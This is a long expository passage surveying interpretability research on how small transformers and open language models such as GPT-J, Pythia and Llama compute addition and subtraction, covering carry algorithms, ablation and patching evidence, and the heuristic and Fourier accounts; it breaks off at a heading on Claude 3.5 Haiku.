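The evidence for the third head is good. On questions without carries, replacing its output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. That fits the proposal, because such questions have no carries for the other two heads to supply, but it doesn't show that those heads handle carries on other questions. The timing of the calculation is clearer. Ablation showed that the model uses nothing it computes before the "=". Removing all the heads at a single later step mostly spoiled one answer digit, and successive steps affected the digits in the order the model writes them.

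This algorithm can pass a carry through one column that sums to 9, but not through two in a row. It gets 45+55=100 right because it works out the hundreds digit from both the tens, which sum to 9, and the units, which produce a carry. In 555+448, it works out the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens, which both sum to 9, so it misses the carry from the units. Followed literally, Quirke and Barez's pseudo-code gives 0003 instead of 1003, and it fails in the same way on 555+446=1001. They predicted from their analysis that the model would fail on such cascades, and it did have a high loss on sums such as 445+555.

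A second model, trained with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same strengths and weaknesses. Models trained on ten- and fifteen-digit sums also had staircase attention.

### Two layers and the electronic full adder

With a second layer, a network can compute which columns produce a carry before it computes which columns receive one. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found this split between layers in six two-layer models with different random starting weights, all of which learned three-digit addition perfectly.

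Attention in the first layer brings together the digits of each column. Activations after this layer form groups based on whether the column sums to 10 or more, with sums of 9 somewhat separate. In the second layer, attention moves this information one column to the left, and the activations regroup based on whether the column needs a carried one. Kruthoff calls the more important of the two heads in this layer the decision head. The final MLP layer then adds the carried one.

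Kruthoff tested these roles by setting each component's output to zero. The results for the hundreds digit show the difference between deciding on a carry and adding it:

| Kind of sum | Example | Accuracy without the decision head | Accuracy without the final MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 123+456=579 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Carry from the tens only | 163+265=428 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Carry from the units through a nine | 155+246=401 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

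Without the MLP layer, the models mostly left out the carried one, and adding it by hand corrected the remaining answers. Without the decision head, they always added a one where it belonged, but also to about half of the hundreds digits that didn't need it. In one model, removing about 86 of the MLP layer's 128 neurons stopped it from carrying but left other sums intact.

Kruthoff compares the network to a full adder, the circuit that adds one column of binary digits in a computer chip. A full adder takes two digits and an incoming carry, and outputs one digit of the sum and an outgoing carry. It consists mainly of two half adders, which each add two binary digits. For 1 + 1 with an incoming carry of 1, the first half adder turns 1 + 1 into the digit 0 and a carry. The second adds the incoming 1 to the 0, giving the digit 1. The carry and this digit form 11, which is three in binary.

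In this comparison, the transformer's first layer corresponds to the first half adder, the second layer's attention passes the signal between columns, and the final MLP layer does the second addition. Removing the MLP layer is like skipping that addition, so the first sum comes out unchanged. Removing the decision head is like using a faulty gate that sometimes outputs a 1 when both inputs are 0.

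Some of these models also have periodic features like those in modular addition. In one model, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagon, and digits 5 apart, such as 2 and 7, share a corner. Sums that need a carried 1 form a second pentagon, rotated by one corner relative to the first. A separate direction in activation space encodes whether the digit is below 5 and whether a carry is needed.

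Kruthoff's main experiments are an easier test of carrying than Quirke and Barez's. The main models output all the answer digits at once rather than one by one, though small models that output one digit at a time gave similar results. All the three-digit sums were below 1,000, so no carry had to pass through more than one column whose digits sum to nine, and Quirke and Barez's single-layer model could already handle one such column. A four-digit model, where a carry may pass through two such columns, also reached perfect accuracy with the same division of labour.

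Models trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data raised this to 93% in one model. Its attention and activations resembled those of the three-digit models, but its final MLP layer no longer clearly added the carried one.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a four-layer model with sparse attention that adds two-digit numbers. The first layer attends to the matching digits, and the second attends to the carry only when the sum needs one. An ordinary model got the same sums right with attention spread over many tokens, so a network can add accurately without this pattern.

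### A carry with three values

Researchers later trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, and worked out an algorithm that handles cascades of any length from left to right. Its main idea is to let a carry be uncertain for a while. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be the digits in column $n$, counting the units as column 0. The first step, base add, ignores carries:

$$SA_n = (a_n + b_n) \bmod 10$$

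The second step gives each column a three-valued carry, where U stands for uncertain:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n+b_n \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } a_n+b_n \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } a_n+b_n = 9 \end{cases}$$

The units column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. A rule called TriAdd then combines a column's value with the value from its right. If the column's own value is certain, TriAdd keeps it, and otherwise it takes the value from the right:

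$$\text{TriAdd}(x,y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x = U \\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Applying the rule until no uncertainty remains gives the resolved carry out of each column, $SV_n = \text{TriAdd}(ST_n, SV_{n-1})$, starting from $SV_0 = ST_0$. The answer digit is $(SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10$, with no carry into the units, and the extra leading digit is the resolved carry out of the last column. For 555 + 448:

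| Column | Digits | Base add | Three-valued carry | Resolved carry out | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9, so their carries are uncertain. The hundreds carry depends on the tens, and the tens carry depends on the units, where 5 + 8 produces a carry of 1. Both uncertain values therefore become 1, and the model can start its answer with 1. If the second number were 443, the units would sum to 8, both uncertain values would become 0, and the answer would be 998.

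TriAdd is associative, so a network can combine the hundreds with the tens first, or the tens with the units, as long as it keeps the columns in order. With eight columns, it can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in three rounds instead of seven. A carry can therefore cascade through more columns than the network has layers. Chip designers use the same method in prefix adders, which *PrefixAgent* (2025) describes. Each binary column produces a "generate" signal if it makes a carry and a "propagate" signal if it would pass one on, which correspond to 1 and U. Another associative operator then combines the signals. A prefix adder resembles this algorithm more closely than a chain of full adders does, because in a chain each column needs the carry from the one before.

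In the five-digit model the team studied in most detail, the calculation starts while the model is still reading the second number. It computes the three-valued carry for the hundreds at the hundreds digit and the one for the tens at the tens digit. At the units digit, it combines the tens with the units. At the "=", it brings in the remaining columns and works out the leading digit. Later, it recalculates one of the carries near the position where it is needed, and relies on the earlier copy only when the two disagree. The team thinks the model first learned a simpler version of this carry, then learned to use extra information available at the earlier position.

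The team also ran the algorithm as an ordinary computer program on a million additions, and it made no errors. This confirms that the procedure is correct but doesn't test whether a network follows it.

Other procedures would give the same answers. One hand-set model on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard weights the digits by powers of ten, and this weighting can reveal a carry without any uncertain values. For 555+448, the three column sums are 9, 9 and 13, and 9/10 + 9/100 + 13/1000 is 1.003, which is at least 1, so the leading digit is 1. For 555+444 the total is 0.999, so there is no carry. The margin between the total and 1 shrinks tenfold with every extra digit, and that model uses high-precision numbers.

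### The evidence from 46 models

The team trained 16 models on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They first reproduced Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, which got 12,621 of a million questions wrong. Adding attention heads or an extra token before the answer didn't help. Adding more cascades to the training data made a one-layer model learn faster but didn't improve its final performance. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. Two five-digit models of this kind made no errors in a million questions, and the fifteen-digit model made ten.

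Training data still mattered. The team altered 60% of the questions to include more hard cases, for instance by changing random digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. Of the 46 models, 29 got more than 99.99% of questions right. Accurate models could solve sums such as 555555555+444444448=1000000003, where one carry passes through eight columns that each sum to 9.

To compare the models, the team divided each into nodes, where a node is one attention head or MLP layer at one token position. They then searched automatically for nodes that could perform each step of the algorithm for each column. A candidate had to attend to the digits used in that step at a suitable point in the text, and ablating it had to cause errors on questions that require the step. The search found the same basic steps in all 27 accurate models that could add, while the other two accurate models could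 only subtract.

The models shared the same core algorithm but differed considerably in the details. The same step could run in different heads, or two heads could share it. Some models calculated a yes-or-no carry that the algorithm does not need. The number of backup nodes also varied.

The researchers searched for steps they had already specified, so the search can show that a network has suitable parts but not that those parts carry out the steps. They also plotted the outputs of heads that were supposed to supply three-valued carries, and the outputs formed three clusters, for sums of 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. The power-of-ten method does not require these clusters, so they favour the three-valued account, at least at those nodes.

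The team also tested whether the mapped nodes are sufficient for addition. A two-layer five-digit model has 152 nodes, 48 of which are in the map of the addition circuit. With every other node set to its average output, accuracy was 0.94. With the other nodes given activations from a different question, it fell to 0.62, probably because those activations can hold a specific but wrong carry or digit. Random sets of nodes scored 0.00, so the map identifies the right part of the network.

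### Moving a carry from one question to another

Ablation can show that a node matters, but not that it passes on a carry. The team therefore patched activations between questions in four models trained on six- or eight-digit numbers, two for addition and two for both operations.

In a cascade, the outcome depends on the first column to the right of the columns whose digits sum to 9. In 555+448, this is the units column. If a component holds the resolved carry, replacing its activation with the one from 555+443 should change the tens digit from 0 to 9, because 5+3 makes no carry. Any replacement might disturb the network, so the test needs a matched control, such as the activation from 555+447, which has a different units digit but the same deciding carry. With that replacement, the tens digit should stay at 0.

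These tests confirmed that the models pass on resolved carries. Several interchangeable heads deliver the carry to the position that writes the digit, where a component the team calls the combiner adds it to the column's sum. When the team gradually moved the combiner's input from "no carry" to "carry", its output switched abruptly, as one would expect for a yes-or-no signal. The "=" position stores carry information for later use, but path patching ruled it out as the source.

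The tests did not identify which head, if any, selects the deciding column. TriAdd is supposed to make that selection, so the evidence is stronger for the resolved carry than for the steps that produce it. In models with 10 to 13 digits, "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together in activation space, and probes could no longer locate the source. The team attributes this to more digits sharing a limited numerical range, not to a change of algorithm.

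In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) used matched patching to locate carries in a model that multiplies four-digit numbers. Carries are harder in multiplication because they can be much larger than 1, and here they reach 30. The three models trained with a space between digits got 78–89% of products right, while the only model trained without spaces got 1%. They suggest that the space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

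In the best model, the activations at the space before each digit form a ring, and the angle around the ring follows the size of the incoming carry. To test whether the model uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues took questions with an incoming carry of 10 in the thousands column and replaced the activation at the space before that digit with one from a question with a carry of 5. They paired questions whose sums in that column were equal or as close as possible. When they patched after the fifth of six layers, the digit changed as predicted in 84% of cases, and patching any other position had almost no effect.

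Matching the questions was essential. In a similar test on another column, with every layer patched, matched questions gave the predicted digit in 85–95% of cases. An average over unmatched questions gave it in only about 10%, because the column sum changed along with the carry. But because matched questions have the same column sum, the patched activation could hold either the carry alone or the carry already added to the sum. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with different column sums would distinguish these two possibilities.

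The carry doesn't always take the same route either. For the next column to the left, it first appears at the space before the neighbouring, higher digit, and only later at its own. Testing only the expected position would have suggested that the model had no carry in the middle layers. Satariyan and colleagues haven't identified the heads that move the carry.

### Subtraction with the parts of addition

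Borrows in subtraction cascade much as carries do in addition. A column borrows from its left neighbour if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and doesn't if the upper digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only when the column on its right borrows from it. In 5003 − 2007, the units must borrow because 3 is less than 7. The tens and hundreds both have 0 − 0, so the borrow passes through them to the thousands, and the answer is 2996.

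A model that writes the sign first also has to know which number is larger before it writes any digit. One model partly guesses, using the fact that a positive answer is more likely when the first digit of the question is 8 or 9, though this cue is sometimes wrong. Subtraction was also harder to learn by itself, and only two of the seven subtraction-only models were accurate.

For some of the mixed models, the team copied the weights of a trained addition model into a larger network, then trained that network on both addition and subtraction. In one such model, 48 of the 96 nodes in use came from the addition model. After training, 42 of these 48 were used for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer, so most were used for two or three kinds of question. A head that had supplied only the base sum of a column typically learned to supply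 the two kinds of difference as well, and heads that had handled carries learned to handle borrows.

The team found the same sharing in mixed models that started from random weights, which suggests that the reuse wasn't simply a result of starting with copied nodes. When the researchers kept restoring the original addition weights during training, models with copied nodes didn't become accurate at both operations nearly as quickly.

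The same heads prepare several possible answers at once, so the model has to select the right one. Patching all the inputs to the final combiner from an addition question into a subtraction question produced the correct addition digit in 96% of cases, so the two operations must share that last step. No single direction in activation space could switch the model between addition and subtraction.

In one six-digit model, carries and borrows have simple but different representations. The two kinds of subtraction store their borrow along nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical). The carry direction is almost unrelated to the borrow direction, with a similarity of about 0.21. So although addition and subtraction share components, the carry and borrow signals inside them are largely separate.

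### The heads that ablation missed

Sharing also exposed a gap in the team's map. They had built it largely by ablating nodes one at a time and keeping those whose removal caused errors. When they ran a mixed model with only the mapped nodes intact, it still chose the correct sign every time, so it could still determine which operation to perform and which number was larger. But it got particular digits wrong in subtraction.

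The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the model outputs those digits. In the six-digit model, three heads delivered the same borrow, so each looked unimportant when it alone was removed. The search had found some of these heads useful for other tasks but had missed their role in subtraction.

The team found the gap by testing whether the map was sufficient, and closed it by restoring about ten nodes, which raised accuracy on subtraction to at least 0.94. Adding random nodes instead had little effect until there were about 80, so the improvement didn't come merely from a larger circuit.

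The resolved borrow could be read without error from the heads' combined output. Patching the whole group's output changed the digit as predicted every time, while matched controls never changed it. Patching a single head's output had almost no effect. In the eight-digit mixed model, one head, rather than three, delivered the borrow. The team doesn't know where either model resolves the borrow before these heads deliver it.

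Addition models have the same kind of redundancy. No single node was necessary in the models tested, but removing all the nodes assigned to one step did cause failures. The difference between removing one node and removing the whole group was larger for 13-digit addition than for 5-digit addition, so spare capacity on a small task doesn't fully explain the backups. Ablating nodes one at a time may therefore miss more in larger models, where researchers rely on this method most.

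In the 46-model study, only the four models used for patching had the detailed causal tests. The evidence that the others share a common skeleton comes from the automated search and ablation. The maps also become less detailed as models grow, and the tests of sufficiency and repair used one random seed for each model and type of question. The team does not claim that large language models add in this way. Those models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. Other studies, including *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), test whether these models' single-digit circuits also pass on carries.

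## How open language models add two numbers

Large language models learn addition while learning to predict text, and two research groups have described in detail how they do it. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that a model combines many rough rules, none of which gives the answer by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that a model adds angles, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models with about 6 and 7 billion parameters. Nikankin's group also studied Llama 3, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied Llama 3.1.

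These models have a single token for every whole number up to several hundred (999 in the Llama models). "226" is one token, and so is the answer to 226 − 68. Unlike the small transformers trained only on arithmetic, they produce the whole answer in one step, and the ones, tens and hundreds digits never appear as separate tokens.

### Where the addition happens

The two groups agree on the general layout. Nikankin and colleagues found three stages in Llama 3 8B. First, the first MLP layer adds basic information about each number at its position. For example, one neuron in this layer fires for numbers that end in 8, and another for numbers above 100. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the "=". Three of these heads serve all four arithmetic operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number. Addition needs six heads to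 reach a faithfulness of 0.97, while multiplication needs 20 to reach 0.90. Finally, the MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer from the copied information.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found that the model switches abruptly from copying information to calculating, and that by the middle of the network everything it needs is at the last position, the "=". Yan ran the model on pairs of three-digit sums and replaced parts of the residual stream in one run with those from the other. Up to layer 16 of 32, replacing every position except the last transferred the other sum's answer about 99% of the time, while replacing only the last position never did. From layer 17 onwards, replacing only the last position always transferred the answer, and replacing the others almost never did. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher when Yan switched off attention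 from layer 18 onwards, but collapsed when Yan switched it off from layer 16.

A larger and older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has a similar division of labour. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the unembedding after every layer to see which token the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The numbers from the question sometimes appeared as the top prediction after an attention layer but never after an MLP layer, which suggests that attention brings them in. For sums with larger numbers, the right answer became a likely prediction only around layers 35 to 40 of 44, whereas for sums below 100 it emerged as early as layer 26. GPT-2 XL, which can't do arithmetic, lacks this division of labour, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the division is necessary for arithmetic.

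None of this explains how the MLP layers get from two numbers to their sum, and this is where the two accounts differ.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit by activation patching, using 100 prompts per operation that the model had completed correctly. The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.96, but it contains whole MLP layers, so they then patched single neurons in the layers that produce the answer. Very few neurons had a large effect, and the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of its neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differ considerably between operations, so they analysed each operation separately.

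To find out what a neuron does, they recorded its activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. They also converted the vector that it adds to the stream into a score for each number token. One neuron in layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic, because it connects a pattern in the question to a set of plausible answers. Most of the heuristics they describe are of three kinds:

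- Range heuristics apply when one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain interval.
- Remainder heuristics apply when one of them leaves a certain remainder, such as 3 after division by 5.
- Pattern heuristics apply when one of them has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.

Together, loose rules like these can single out one number. The researchers' running example is 226 − 68 = 158. Suppose four neurons respond to this question, each following a rule of one of these kinds and adding one point to the logit of every answer that fits. The range rule is the one from layer 24, and the other three are illustrations.

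| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. No neuron needs the exact answer to fire. The rough sizes of 226 and 68 are enough to place the difference between 150 and 180. Both numbers are even, so their difference is too. Dividing 226 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 68 by 5 leaves 3, so the difference leaves 3 (1 − 3 is −2, and adding 5 gives 3). The tens digit is harder to work out, because it depends on whether subtracting the units requires a borrow.

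A real model uses many more neurons per question, with unequal weights. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even, and don't favour particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply information to later layers.

### How strong is the evidence for heuristics?

The researchers used an automatic procedure to label neurons. If a rule covers 1,000 questions, the procedure takes the 1,000 questions on which the neuron is most active and counts how many of them the rule covers. For rules that favour particular answers, it also takes into account how much the neuron promotes the right answer. If the overlap exceeds 60%, the neuron is labelled with that rule, and a neuron can have several labels. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one label.

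That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron has to match only one rule from a list that includes intervals of several widths, eleven different divisors and many digit patterns. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they chose the kinds of rule themselves, by looking at activation patterns that people can recognise.

The ablations are better evidence. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons labelled with a given rule and tested the model on 100 questions that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy generally fell more on the questions the rule covers, where it dropped from 95% to 66% on average. The model still got most of these questions right, partly because the neurons don't fire on every question their rule covers and partly because other rules also favour the right answer.

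In the second, they removed, for each question, the neurons that best match any of the rules covering it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't cover the question. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers chose these neurons from their labels, without measuring their effect on the question, so the labels predict which neurons matter for a given question.

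They also tracked Pythia's heuristics through training. The heuristics were already the main source of accuracy in the earliest version that could do arithmetic reasonably well, and the final set built up gradually from there. They saw no sign of the switch from one method to another that happens in grokking.

The account is weaker at explaining mistakes. The questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, the opposite of what one would expect if the model failed because too few rules covered a question. The matching neurons together raised the right answer's logit less on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, but the difference was small and the sample was only 50 questions of each kind.

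### Numbers on a helix

Before either account, Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that pretrained language models add using Fourier features, which are periodic. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they studied a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL alongside GPT-J and another small model. They found that MLP layers use long-period features to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use short-period features to work out remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

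Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they are the core of it. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. It varied strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, it also contained a direction along which the activation rises steadily with the number. The researchers put the two together in one formula for the stream at a number $a$:

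$$h(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\,\big]^{\top}$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted constants that places the nine terms in the stream. With a single period, this describes a helix, where the angle repeats while the height keeps rising. With four periods, there are four circles that share one height. The number 68 is at the even point of the first circle, at 3 on the second, at 8 on the third and about two thirds of the way round the fourth. The period of 100 was partly a judgement call. It was prominent in the data, but the researchers also favoured it because people write numbers in base 10.

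A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the stream at that number with a version of the original one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They compared several versions:

| What replaces the stream at the first number | Rise in the right answer's logit (best layer) |
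|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the height | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, and most of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just anything. Deleting the helix from the stream did about as much damage as deleting the whole stream at that position.

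The helix was less successful on other tasks, doing worse than the nine most variable directions when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$. The model's representation of a number therefore probably contains more than the helix, even if addition uses little of the rest.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers by their positions on a straight line, which would be simpler than using circles. The line they fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding positions along it got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Distinguishing 68 from 69 on a line requires extreme precision, whereas the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

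### From two helices to one

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the following steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into logits.

They call this the Clock, after the procedure in networks that add modulo a prime. Several results support this account. At some layers, replacing the stream at the last position with a nine-term helix for the sum works better than replacing it with its 27 most variable directions. From layer 14 to layer 18, this helix fits the output of the MLP layers increasingly well, and these MLP layers affect the answer mainly through later layers. After layer 18, the fit gets worse and the MLP layers affect the logits more directly,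 as expected if they convert the helix into an answer.

The pattern also appears in single neurons. GPT-J gets 80% of the test sums right using about 1% of its neurons, with every other neuron held at its average value. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall in waves as the two numbers and their sum increase, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced each input with a fitted combination of such waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

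The helix may also explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model answers a two-digit sum with a wrong number, that number is exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other wrong answers to involve a carry, which suggests that failing to carry isn't the cause. Numbers that are 10 apart share the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the helix could make them easy to confuse. If a candidate answer scored the cosine of its angular distance from the right one on each of the four circles, with equal weights, the right answer would get 4 points, an answer 10 away would get 3.81, and an answer 1 away would get 1.12. GPT-J's logits show a strong period of 10. However, neurons that respond to the last digit would cause the same mistakes, so the errors aren't evidence for the helix over a bag of heuristics.

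The biggest gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that certain layers turn helices for the two numbers into one for the sum, but not how they do it. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities behind modular addition, which require multiplying features of one number by features of the other, but they could not find this multiplication in the model. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum has less influence on the answer. They think this model may use other methods as well.

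### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because a single neuron can fit both. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that fires when the answer leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its activity as a wave with period 5 that peaks at 3, 8, 13 and so on. The other rules in the 226 − 68 example also fit both accounts. "Even" is a wave with period 2, "tens digit is 5" repeats every 100, and a range corresponds to a stretch of the height or of the circle with period 100. For the remainder neuron to fire correctly, the model has to combine the remainders of two numbers, which is small-scale modular arithmetic, and the heuristics account leaves open how it does this.

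Counts in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) suggest that much of the bag is periodic. The researchers used Nikankin and colleagues' method to label the important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. On ordinary sums, 808 neurons matched a digit pattern in the answer, 596 matched a remainder of the answer and 387 matched a range, with some neurons counted more than once. The labels are fairly loose, though, since only 54% of the neurons received the same labels when the same kind of sums were presented as symbols, code and word problems.

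Some heuristics don't fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron that fires when the answer is a multiple of 8, and the numbers it raises most are 192, 384 and 288. The helix's four circles can't produce this pattern by themselves, because they all return to the same point after 100 steps and so can't distinguish 8 from 108, which isn't a multiple of 8. It is unclear how much such neurons matter for addition.

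The groups also focused on different models and addition problems. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 300 and no instructions in the prompt. Under those conditions, GPT-J got 23% of additions right and Pythia 30%. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, with numbers below 100 and a short instruction, and there GPT-J got 81% right and Pythia 77%. Each group's account is best supported in the kind of model that group studied most. Removing heuristic neurons has a stronger effect in the Llama models than in GPT-J and Pythia, while the helix for the sum works better in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama 3.1. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from real differences between the models.

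Labelling more neurons won't settle the matter, since both accounts predict neurons that respond to remainders and ranges. They differ on how the neurons fit together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron only has to raise some suitable answers, and there is no need for any order among them. In a Fourier computation, three further things should be true:

- Neurons with the same period should write to the same plane in the stream, and their outputs should add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on the circle.
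- Turning that arrow should change the answer to the number at the new angle.
- The planes should carry nearly all of the information that determines the answer.

### What the 2026 studies found

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that a common test for Fourier features proves very little. Researchers check whether a model's number representations vary strongly at certain periods, which appears as spikes in a spectrum. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word embeddings that predate large language models, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

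They also proved that a spike doesn't guarantee usable information about remainders. For example, if even numbers average 1 along some direction and odd numbers average −1, the spectrum has a spike at period 2. But if individual numbers are scattered by 50 either way, the direction is almost useless for telling odd from even. Fu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger spike at period 10, but a linear probe could read last digits only from the transformer, where it scored 85 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). This weakens arguments based on spectra alone. It affects Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument less, because they used the spectrum to choose their periods and then tested the helix by patching.

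*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for the Fourier account. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix had worked least well, and isolated 28 neurons in one MLP layer that do much of the adding, both in plain sums and in questions about dates and times. The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the plane for its own period. In the example they plot, 18 + 4, each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to 22.

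The group with period 2 shows how the two accounts fit together. It has two neurons, one that fires when an even and an odd number make an odd answer, and one that fires when two even numbers make an even answer. Either neuron would count as a heuristic. When Feucht and colleagues removed both on questions that add a number of months to a month, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This would be expected if the two neurons supplied the wave with period 2, which distinguishes neighbouring numbers.

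Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to read the angles of a sum, then changed the stream to turn the arrows to the angles of a different total. The model's output generally changed to the new total, but only when they made the new arrows ten times as long as the originals. They think this suggests that the Fourier features alone may not fully override what later layers compute, so the third prediction is still in doubt.

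Their work also suggests how Llama might do the missing multiplication. Each neuron in a Llama MLP layer computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them, unlike neurons in GPT-J and Pythia. If one value depended on the first number and the other on the second, a neuron could produce the products that the trigonometric identities need. About 17 of the 28 neurons work this way on questions about dates and times. But on plain sums, both values depend on both numbers in all 28, so the exact calculation remains unclear.

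Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested how much of the answer the Fourier planes carry. They trained a search for a small set of directions in the stream that control the answer, so that swapping the values along them between two questions swaps the answers. They then ranked these directions by how closely they line up with the Fourier planes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 best-aligned directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google, the 11 best-aligned recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and only both sets together had the full effect. Setting the angles directly produced the intended number in 52% of attempts in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, although Gemma's activations also have a clear circular structure. Juan and colleagues conclude that Fourier structure is a signature of arithmetic but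 not necessarily how a model does it.

In Llama 3.1, "heuristics" and "Fourier features" are largely two descriptions of the same neurons, though the Fourier description also covers how those neurons work together. Gemma 4 needs a different or at least a fuller explanation. This may be because it reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected such models to need extra steps to combine the digits. But Gemma also differs from Llama in size and training, so comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible.

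## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by kinds of rule they had chosen themselves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace a sum without first deciding what its steps would look like. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the paper's examples is 36 + 59.

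### Building an attribution graph

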